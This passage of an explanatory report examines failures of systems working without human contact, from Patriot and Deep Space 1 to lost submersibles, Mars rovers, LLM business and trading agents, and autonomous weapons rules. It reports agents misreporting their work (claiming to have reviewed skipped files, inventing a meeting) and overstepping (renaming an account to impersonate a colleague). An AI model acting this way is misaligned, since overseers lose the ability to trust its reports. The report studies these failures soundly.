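The models' accuracy fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so the length of the conversation did not cause their decline.

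Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now commonly reason this way, so this narrow form of the effect probably matters less than it did in 2025. Errors can still build on one another in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although such judgements are subjective.

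Newer results on long tasks vary widely between models. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found that average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones. Qwen3 30B completed 22.2 per cent of the long tasks, but would have been expected to complete 33 per cent if its errors had been independent. The three most reliable models still completed at least 79 per cent of the very long tasks. In Mittal's experiments, accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long run to 44 per cent in the last third, but most of the models were small or old.

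Errors also tend to start early and stay unnoticed. In half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first fault occurred in the first fifth of the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible effect was two-thirds of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents correct their mistakes.

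Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's failure rate rises during a task. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person takes to complete them. Ord first found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results reasonably well, but in February 2026 concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls as a task continues.

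Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. Half of all runs get through the first hour. Most of these are on easy tasks, so 82 per cent of them get through the second. The failure rate appears to fall sharply, although it stays the same for every task.

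Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao used repeated runs in METR's older data and found evidence against a constant or falling rate for all five leading models. On newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and for tasks with measured human times, the results were unclear for every leading model. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. People planning a mission of several months therefore have no good evidence that an agent becomes safer, or more dangerous, the longer it works.

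### How long a fault continues

The delay before operators can correct a fault affects the amount of damage more directly than it affects the chance that a fault begins. If a fault begins just after operators contact a machine and causes one harmful act every six hours, the machine may commit about 4 harmful acts before they stop it when contact is daily, and about 120 when contact is monthly. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the averages are about half as large.

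The expected number of harmful acts grows with exposure multiplied by delay. At the rate used earlier, twenty vehicles would develop about 4.3 such faults in 90 days. With the same software and sea conditions, that means an average of about 9 harmful acts across the fleet if contact is daily, and about 260 if it is monthly.

Contact also limits how far mistakes can build on one another. If somebody returned the boat to the middle of the channel every 100 steps, a 1,000-step journey would become ten short ones, each with at most about 0.5 expected errors. The worst case for the whole journey would then be about 5 expected errors instead of 50.

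But besides a working link, a correction needs somebody to notice the fault, find its cause, and prepare and deliver a fix. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO reports that officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport, while Ding writes that developers had not made the upgrade a priority.

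The battery was in contact throughout those ten days. On 21 February the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the search area, but it did not specify how many hours would cause this. Telling users to restart the computer every few hours would have dealt with the fault without new software.

The harm caused by a delay in stopping a faulty system depends on how fast the system acts. Knight Capital's trading program lost about $10 million a minute, so a 45-minute delay was far too long. An instrument that takes one faulty reading a day might do little harm in a month.

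### Losing the record of what went wrong

If a machine never returns, its engineers may never learn why. That raises the risk for the next machines, which go out with the same fault.

The Patriot had no built-in recorder. US commanders had portable ones but chose not to connect them, because they feared that the recorders might interact with the system and shut it down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the timing fault.

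Missing records can also make a fleet look safer than it is. Suppose the combination that arises once in 10,000 hours always sinks the vehicle. If twenty vehicles went out for 90 days, about four would be lost, and the other sixteen would return with 34,560 hours of records in which the combination never appears. An engineer who blamed storms for the losses and counted only the returned records could apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the combination arises less than once in 11,520 hours. That conclusion would be wrong because the records of the combination were lost with the vehicles.

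Surviving records may also be misleading. In one public collection of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the controlling model in 26 of 58 cases, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection had mostly blamed a different agent for these failures. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which, in 68 per cent of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. In four-fifths of those runs, the agents either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files. An agent's account of a long mission is therefore a poor substitute for an independent record.

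### When time adds little risk

If a system's surroundings are stable, its parameters are frozen and it carries nothing over from one task to the next, the risk of failure per hour doesn't rise the longer it runs. Longer running still exposes it to more inputs that could make it fail, but this exposure can level off. A frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input can't fail on an input it has already handled correctly. In a closed setting where the same few hundred inputs recur exactly, it will have met nearly all of them within weeks, and after that few new combinations appear. In an open setting such as the sea, new ones may keep appearing for as long as the system runs.

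A safe resting state, in which a machine can stop and wait without doing harm, also limits the effect of time. Floating at the surface is one example. A vehicle that stops after its first harmful act commits one such act instead of 120, even if nobody comes for a month. An aircraft in flight has no such state. Waiting can also do harm, since the agent that waited for Alex Turner never restored its account's proper name.

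Self-correction can matter more than a low rate of error. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model, using invented numbers, in which a run is sound, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a sound run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of being lost. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 10 per cent of all runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 per cent survive 100 steps, but losses continue and only about 40 per cent survive 200.

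Recovery depends on noticing the error. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents reported a faulty tool in 91 per cent of trials when it gave an explicit error message, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Hidden interactions may often cause errors without an explicit message, as happened in most of the software incidents in Prokop's collection.

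## What happened in spacecraft, submersibles and AI agents left to work alone

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent spent about a day in control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched the previous October to test new technology. The program had no learned components, although NASA called it artificial intelligence, and it reasoned from rules and models that people had written. It still failed in flight because of an interaction that its tests had missed, so it provides a baseline for comparison with systems that learn.

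### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent had three parts. A planner turned the mission's goals into a sequence of tasks, the Executive carried out the plan by sending commands to the spacecraft, and a third part diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch the program off.

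Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. At 7 a.m. the next day, SpaceDaily reported, the team noticed that the program had not shut down the ion engine as planned. One part of the program, the Executive, had stopped issuing commands while other parts kept working. Because the spacecraft was healthy, the engineers left the program running while they collected data. They halted it at 4:10 p.m. and had found the fault by late afternoon.

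Two tasks that ran side by side had each ended up waiting for the other, which programmers call a deadlock. The first task used a counter to check whether the second had sent it a new signal. If the counter had not changed, the first task went to sleep until the next signal. After waking, it sent a signal back, which the second task needed before it could continue. The outcome depended on when the second task's signal arrived:

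| Arrival of the signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the first task checks the counter | It notices the new count and carries on |
| After the check but before it goes to sleep | It sleeps through the signal, and both tasks wait for ever |
| After it has gone to sleep | It wakes and carries on |

Programmers prevent this by making the check and the sleep indivisible, so that nothing can happen between them. Here they had left that protection out.

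The team had tested Remote Agent for 18 months and found between 100 and 200 bugs, most of which they found on simple simulators. Accurate copies of the spacecraft's systems were scarce and ran no faster than real time, so the engineers used them mainly to test the expected course of events. The deadlock did not appear in more than 300 hours on the flight testbed. Muscettola, a member of the team, told the reporter McHale that it had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth either.

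The 300 hours are weaker evidence than they sound. By the rule of three, they exclude only rates above one failure in 100 hours, and a program with that rate has an 18 per cent chance of failing within 20 hours, roughly the time that passed before the team noticed the problem. The 3,000 runs are harder to reconcile with bad luck. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which tasks take turns depends heavily on the operating system and whatever else is running, and that the tests did not control it. In effect, the program faced a distribution shift between testing and flight, although it was not a trained model.

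Two years earlier, Havelund's group had found the same mistake in another part of the code. The group used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified version of some software can reach, including every order in which its tasks can take turns. In April and May 1997, they reduced about 3,000 lines of the Executive to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. The checker typically explored the model in 20 seconds or less and found five errors, four of which arose from tasks taking turns in an unexpected order. The group was evaluating the method, so it did not check the whole program, and the code that later failed did not exist until after the analysis had ended.

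After the failure, the mission team gave the group the source code and challenged it to find the fault without help. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines on the Friday and Saturday. By Sunday morning the others had built a model in which the checker found the deadlock. It helped that they had heard the failure involved communication between two processes, and that several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

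Timing and a difference between the test bench and the spacecraft were therefore enough to hide an interaction in software that did not learn. But its rules made the fault easier to find. Once somebody suspected the gap between two instructions, a checker could try every order of events around it, whereas a neural network has no such pair of instructions to suspect. The engineers wrote a correction but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. They ran a new six-hour scenario that Friday with the fault still in place, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

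### Submersibles lost under ice

Unlike Deep Space 1, a submersible deep under an ice shelf usually can't send its engineers data about what has gone wrong. UNIDIR used submersibles as an example of machines whose hidden interactions could occur unobserved.

Ran was a seven-metre research vehicle owned by the University of Gothenburg. Its operators programmed each route in advance, but it could make some decisions based on its surroundings, and its navigation system brought it back to open water. The university's *Ran* gives its longest possible dive as 36 hours and its acoustic range as only 2 to 3 kilometres. In 2022, it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 27 days, went as far as 17 kilometres in, and worked for over 24 hours at a time without communication, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

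The team returned in January 2024, and Ran repeated one of its dives under Dotson. After the next dive, it did not appear at the meeting point. University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how the ship broke off its journey home and how searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a partner in the research, dates the loss to the first weekend of February and thinks Ran is very likely still under the ice.

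Anna Wåhlin, who led the expedition, said, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice". She suspects that Ran got into trouble and then something stopped it from getting out. Those two events could have been a hidden interaction, but they could also have been a simple breakdown followed by an empty battery, and nobody has the vehicle or its records. The university has not blamed Ran's software, learned or otherwise.

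Wåhlin also said that more than 40 earlier missions under ice had given the team confidence. By the rule of three, 40 missions without a loss rule out only a risk above about 7.5 per cent per mission. At that rate, a team would have a better than even chance of losing the vehicle within ten more missions. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says that Ran II is due in the winter of 2026–27 and will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. These precautions are sensible, but they do not show what happened to the first vehicle.

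Autosub2, a British vehicle, disappeared under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica on 16 February 2005. Griffiths and Trembanis place it beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the shelf's edge. A beacon showed where it was, but nobody could reach it, so the inquiry could not identify the actual cause and estimated probabilities instead (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put the probability that the underlying fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52 per cent, in maintenance at 25 per cent and in design at 14 per cent.

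If an abort ended that mission, a safety feature helped cause the loss. An aborting vehicle drops a weight and floats up, which lets a ship collect it in open water but can trap it against the underside of an ice shelf.

The emergency weight had also failed to save Autosub2 in an earlier trial, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*. A fault in the altimeter, which measures height above the seabed, let the vehicle plough through soft sediment until its nose was full of mud. It dropped its weight, but the mud had made it too heavy to rise. The weight was there to deal with faults, and mud on the seabed is normally harmless, but the altimeter fault and the mud together kept the emergency system from working. The crew discovered this through acoustic tracking four hours into the mission.

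The causes are clearest for vehicles that people recovered. Autosub3 disappeared in the Celtic Sea and spent weeks on the seabed before a ship retrieved it. National Oceanography Centre engineers could then establish that a faulty navigation sensor had sent it the wrong way, and that it had hit the bottom and become entangled in a discarded fishing net. In 2019, a search for Ernest Shackleton's ship *Endurance* in the Weddell Sea lost the vehicle AUV7. Baird Maritime's *Search for famed explorer’s sailship lost in 1915 called off* explains that a large piece of floating ice had moved into the survey area and blocked its signals. Another vehicle, AUV 9, lost contact under an ice floe during a trial. Lu's *Voyage to Antarctica* reports that the crew broke through ice 6 to 10 metres thick before they found its signal and sent down a remotely operated vehicle.

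The best statistics come from *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, 2001), which examined the faults from 240 missions of an earlier Autosub. Most faults resulted from human error, and failures rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy. High-impact faults occurred while the vehicle was under way on 11 missions, or about one in 22. The failure rate fell with distance. On a 150-kilometre mission, the chance of a fault was 40 per cent at launch, but 35 per cent for a vehicle that had covered the first 10 kilometres without one.

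That decline does not show that a vehicle becomes safer the longer it is alone. Griffiths and colleagues pooled missions that ranged from 90 seconds in a dock to 53 hours on the edge of a hurricane, and 30 to 40 per cent of the vehicle's embedded software changed over the course of those missions. As Zhao found with AI agents, mixing easy and hard missions can make the overall rate fall even if the rate on each mission is constant.

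### Driving on Mars

Rovers report back far more often than vehicles under ice, but a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there as it drives. For Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, people choose the general route, and an on-board system called AutoNav picks the path between fixed points along it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AutoNav's path-selection program, ENav, which works in two stages, checks cautiously for collisions and allows for wheel slip.

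Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, set by Opportunity over 14 years. Perseverance used ENav for about 90 per cent of its first 32.1 kilometres.

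Perseverance's longest autonomous drive covered 699.9 metres over three days. According to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*, growing uncertainty about the rover's position prevented longer ones. The error builds up with distance, as the Patriot's timing error built up with running time. An error of a few metres that would hardly matter on open ground can matter a great deal in a narrow passage between rocks. Engineers knew about this interaction, so they kept drives short. They have since given the rover a way to work out its own location.

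*The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) reports that the Curiosity rover's wheels wore out unexpectedly fast early in its mission. Planners on Earth responded by favoring soft ground over rock, which reduced the load on the wheels but eventually led to other problems. When the Opportunity rover got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, people needed more than five weeks to free it. The rovers drove themselves on familiar terrain, and people could take days or weeks to handle the exceptions because a stuck rover can usually wait.

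In December 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude did part of the planners' job for NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude orbital images and terrain slope data. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

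The language model ran on Earth. Before transmitting its commands, JPL tested them on a simulated copy of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 variables, and people reviewed the route. JPL's announcement describes the route as made without the input of human planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that the drivers made minor changes. They divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level images that Claude had not received showed the ripples more clearly.

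Both drives went well, but two successes alone rule out only a failure rate above about 78 per cent. The drives are better evidence for the arrangement than for the model, because people with information the model lacked checked the route before the rover moved.

### Agents that ran a business

Language-model agents have worked for longer stretches with less checking, mostly where mistakes do little harm. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and refill the machine over months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the same task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with less money than it started with.

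In one failed run, the model assumed that its stock had arrived on the expected date, but the delivery had not yet come. When it couldn't refill the machine, it decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. The daily fee continued, and the model tried to report it to the FBI as a crime. A late delivery and a fixed fee are ordinary, but together with the model's mistaken assumption they ended the business. Such collapses did not tend to begin when the model's context filled up, so a full context was not the main cause.

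Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested an agent in a real shop. *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the products and prices, answered customers and kept notes, because the full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days.

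On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People reminded it that it was a language model, and it sent several messages to Anthropic's security staff. It recovered after deciding that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and its notes described a meeting about the supposed joke, though no such meeting had taken place. Anthropic had the transcripts but could not say what triggered the confusion or why it ended. Anthropic did note that parts of the setup had misled the agent, which had been told it was using email when it was using the messaging service Slack.

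A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but people still had to catch some mistakes. At one point the agents were ready to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Buying onions is legal, and so are many contracts that fix a future price, but an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

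### A trading agent that revised its own rules

Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes an agent that has managed a trading account since August 2026, using live market prices but no real money. A conventional program monitors prices and applies trading rules. Each night a Claude model reviews the day and proposes changes to those rules, though it cannot give itself more authority or switch a strategy on or off.

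For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change from the nightly review. The model made six proposals, and Zhang approved four. Both rejected proposals were to buy shares nearer their current price after a rise. They passed every automatic check, but Zhang expected prices to fall back. Decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and the slowest took more than three days because of a weekend.

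From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, such changes took effect as soon as they passed the code checks. The agent applied 56 revisions in those five weeks, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. The checks tested whether a revision started from the current version of a strategy and changed only what it was allowed to change, but not whether the revision was wise. The revisions added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. The removals do not prove that those rules were bad, but they do mean that Zhang was now judging rules about a week after they took effect instead of before.

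Zhang could always reach AllPath and talked to it throughout, but some faults still lasted for days. The price-monitoring program checked only strategies marked as active, and all four strategies in use were still marked as drafts. Their stop-losses, rules that sell a share when its price falls too far, were therefore not working, although every screen displayed the strategies normally. In another case, the broker's system reported that orders had succeeded but gave no order numbers, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. Each rule could fire only once, to prevent repeated trades, so AllPath used up five rules on trades that never happened.

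Zhang found both faults by hand in the conventional software around the model. Each involved parts that did what their programmers had written. The model itself had found a similar fault in August. Somebody had limited a holding to "less than 12", meaning 12 per cent, but the program measured holdings as fractions, in which 12 per cent is 0.12, so no holding could reach the limit. A learned component can therefore help to find hidden interactions as well as cause them.

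Zhang was both the operator and an author of the study. It covers seven and a half weeks of one system in a changing market. It compares two ways of running the agent, one after the other, and does not claim that either was safer. An automatic safeguard that would have restored human approval after heavy losses never activated, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

These cases show that hidden interactions can survive long testing and reach working systems, whether or not those systems use learning. They do not provide a general failure rate, because people write about a machine more often when something has gone wrong. They also do not show whether learning makes hidden interactions more common, because nobody sent a learned and a conventional version of the same machine on the same mission. In most of the cases with a known cause, somebody was watching at the time or recovered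 the machine afterwards, so there is little evidence about the most isolated systems.

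## Armed systems out of contact with their commanders

Armed forces have good reasons to want weapons that can work as far from human help as a research vehicle under an ice shelf. Losing such a vehicle harms hardly anyone but its owners, but the same sort of fault in a weapon could kill people.

Most military drones today depend on a continuous link to an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls this link their critical weakness. An enemy can jam it, and hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can block it. Most drones that lose the link crash or drift off course. Operating drones this way also requires a crew, typically three to six people for a strike by one small drone in Ukraine. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides there.

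Some commanders would choose to give up radio contact with a stealthy aircraft, because a transmission can reveal it to an enemy who is listening. Under water, losing contact is hard to avoid, because seawater absorbs most radio signals and sound carries messages slowly and not very far.

CSIS is inconsistent about how far such autonomy has advanced. Its paper first states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from navigating to choosing a target, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. It later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

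Scharre separates three jobs a person can do in an attack: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and acting as a fail-safe who can stop it if something goes wrong. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E did all three while steering a missile by its camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. A program could have steered the missile, but one that simply flew to the given coordinates would not have turned away.

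In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. The error came from a hidden interaction between the system and its surroundings, and Petrov caught it using knowledge that was not part of the system. Scharre concedes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

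People in contact with a machine do not always catch its faults. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased operators' workload and left them struggling to understand what the system was doing. An operator may therefore fail to stop the first wrong attack but still be able to stop the next one.

### One targeting fault in four weapons

Scharre calls the harm that a failing system could do before a person can correct it its damage potential. It depends on the inherent hazard, meaning what the weapon carries and what it attacks, and on the time until someone can step in. It also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel. One way to write this as an upper limit is

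damage ≤ h × min(m, r × t),

where h is the harm from one wrong attack, m the number of shots on board, r the rate at which the weapon finds wrong targets, and t the time until somebody stops it. A longer reach raises r, because the weapon passes more things that it could mistake for a target.

Suppose a drone carries four missiles and finds a wrong target every half-hour. An operator who steps in after 30 minutes limits it to one wrong attack. If the drone is out of contact for eight hours, it finds 16 wrong targets and attacks four of them before running out of missiles. When a drone is out of contact, its ammunition usually limits the number of wrong attacks, rather than the operator's speed.

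To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He assumes all four use the same sensor and targeting program, and that this program mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of the weapons are real. They are HARM, a homing missile, and Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a radar and dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones.

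| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Likely result of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To attack a particular radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target at most, then the operator stops firing |
| Harpy munition | To attack any radar in an area | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each munition already launched |
| Drone that asks permission | To attack each target it reports | Many hours | None if the operator sees the error, otherwise probably one |
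| Drone that does not ask | To send it out | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until its missiles run out |

The HARM also flies without further instructions after launch, but it has little time to search and a narrow view, so being out of contact does not by itself make a weapon very dangerous. The person who fires a HARM can also consider whether the target radar is next to a school, while the person who launches a Harpy can only judge the general risk of attacking radars in that area.

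Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because nobody can get it back. But commanders could send a reusable drone on patrol in peacetime or during a crisis, and if nobody could reach it, its program would in effect determine whether fighting started. Even if the drone correctly identified an enemy radar, attacking it could be a disaster, because commanders might not have wanted to attack at that time.

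### Copies that fail together and enemies that react

Copies of one program can all make the same mistake at the same moment, which different people seldom do. If 100 operators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly aircraft in a given battle, on average one of them will do so, and the chance that all 100 will is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If 100 identical weapons instead share a flaw, and conditions in a given battle have a 1 per cent chance of triggering it in all of them, the average is still one wrong attack per battle, but in one battle out of 100 every weapon attacks a friendly aircraft.

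The machines would also look safer in most records, because 99 per cent of their battles would pass without any mistake, while at least one of the human operators would make the mistake in about 63 per cent of battles. Scharre therefore urges commanders to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type in use at the same time could do.

Buying many different drones offers some protection against shared faults, but common software can remove it. Ukraine uses around 400 types, according to CSIS, and coordinates them through a program called Delta. CSIS expects such programs to eventually choose targets for thousands of drones. If so, a single fault in the program could misdirect drones that share no other parts.

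Opposing weapons can also trigger each other. For example, two rival countries might each fly a patrol drone. One drone turns its targeting radar on any unknown aircraft within 20 kilometres to get a clearer reading. The other fires at anything that points a targeting radar at it. Each has passed all its tests, and neither attacks anything when the other is absent. If an attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0, the interaction formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

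In a similar encounter in Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody died. Such an exchange can therefore happen even with a human in control, but two machines could complete one before any commander knew it had begun.

Scharre compares this danger with the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs worsened a sudden fall in prices. Exchanges can halt trading, and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but no outside authority can stop both sides in a war. Rivals are also unlikely to share their programs for joint tests, because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it.

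### What the US rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest version to January 2023. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

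The 2023 text allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and that its makers have minimised both the probability and the consequences of failure. The policy section sets no failure rate, but it tasks one senior official with overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

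Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision. A weapon out of contact has no such operator, so a lethal one that chooses its own targets would generally need both approvals. Homing missiles like the HARM do not need them, because a person has selected the target. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

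Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The armed services must also test any change they make after the first operational tests, and watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. On a plain reading, these rules cover a network that keeps learning in use. But nobody can test the altered network until the weapon returns, and it may attack something before then.

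The provision most relevant to lost communications requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing, and without a link it can only break off. That works when the weapon can detect the problem. A clock will show that time has run out, but a drone may have nothing on board to show that it has mistaken a friendly radar for an enemy one.

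Jamming could weaken two of these safeguards at once, because an enemy who blocks the radio link may also block satellite navigation. The drone would then lose contact with its operator and might miscalculate whether it was still inside its permitted area. Scharre illustrates such common-mode failures with the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 the plant survived an earthquake and the loss of mains power as its designers had planned, but the earthquake also caused a tsunami that flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators.

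Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed serious intent but judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. CSIS complains that people still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also notes disagreement over the term's meaning, but favours updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

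### Pressure to field and test faster

The Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine approved by officials in April 2026. According to the revised text, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

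ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2026, that shortens the approval process for counter-drone weapons. One military service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon.

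Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since a base without defences may lose people to the next drone attack. Sharing test results between bases also saves work. But a result from one base is good evidence about another only if the conditions match, and hidden interactions make it hard to know which conditions matter. A reviewer who has not thought of the radar on the neighbouring ship will not count it as a material change.

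Connecting the equipment creates more combinations to test. In May 2026 the US Army held a sprint at Fort Carson in Colorado where companies tried to get their separately built systems to exchange data. CSIS supports such integration but wants the armed forces to evaluate the results systematically, by analysing missions afterwards and recording where the autonomous parts fail. It recommends gaining this experience in training exercises before a war. Exercises are a good way to find interactions among a country's own systems, but they can include only an imagined version of the enemy's systems.

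Congress may turn part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill, completed in June 2026, would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would make the requirement harder for a later defence secretary to drop, but would not by itself settle how anyone should exercise judgement over a weapon that is out of contact.

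### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The member states agreed instead that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions in the meantime, although the existing laws of war still apply.

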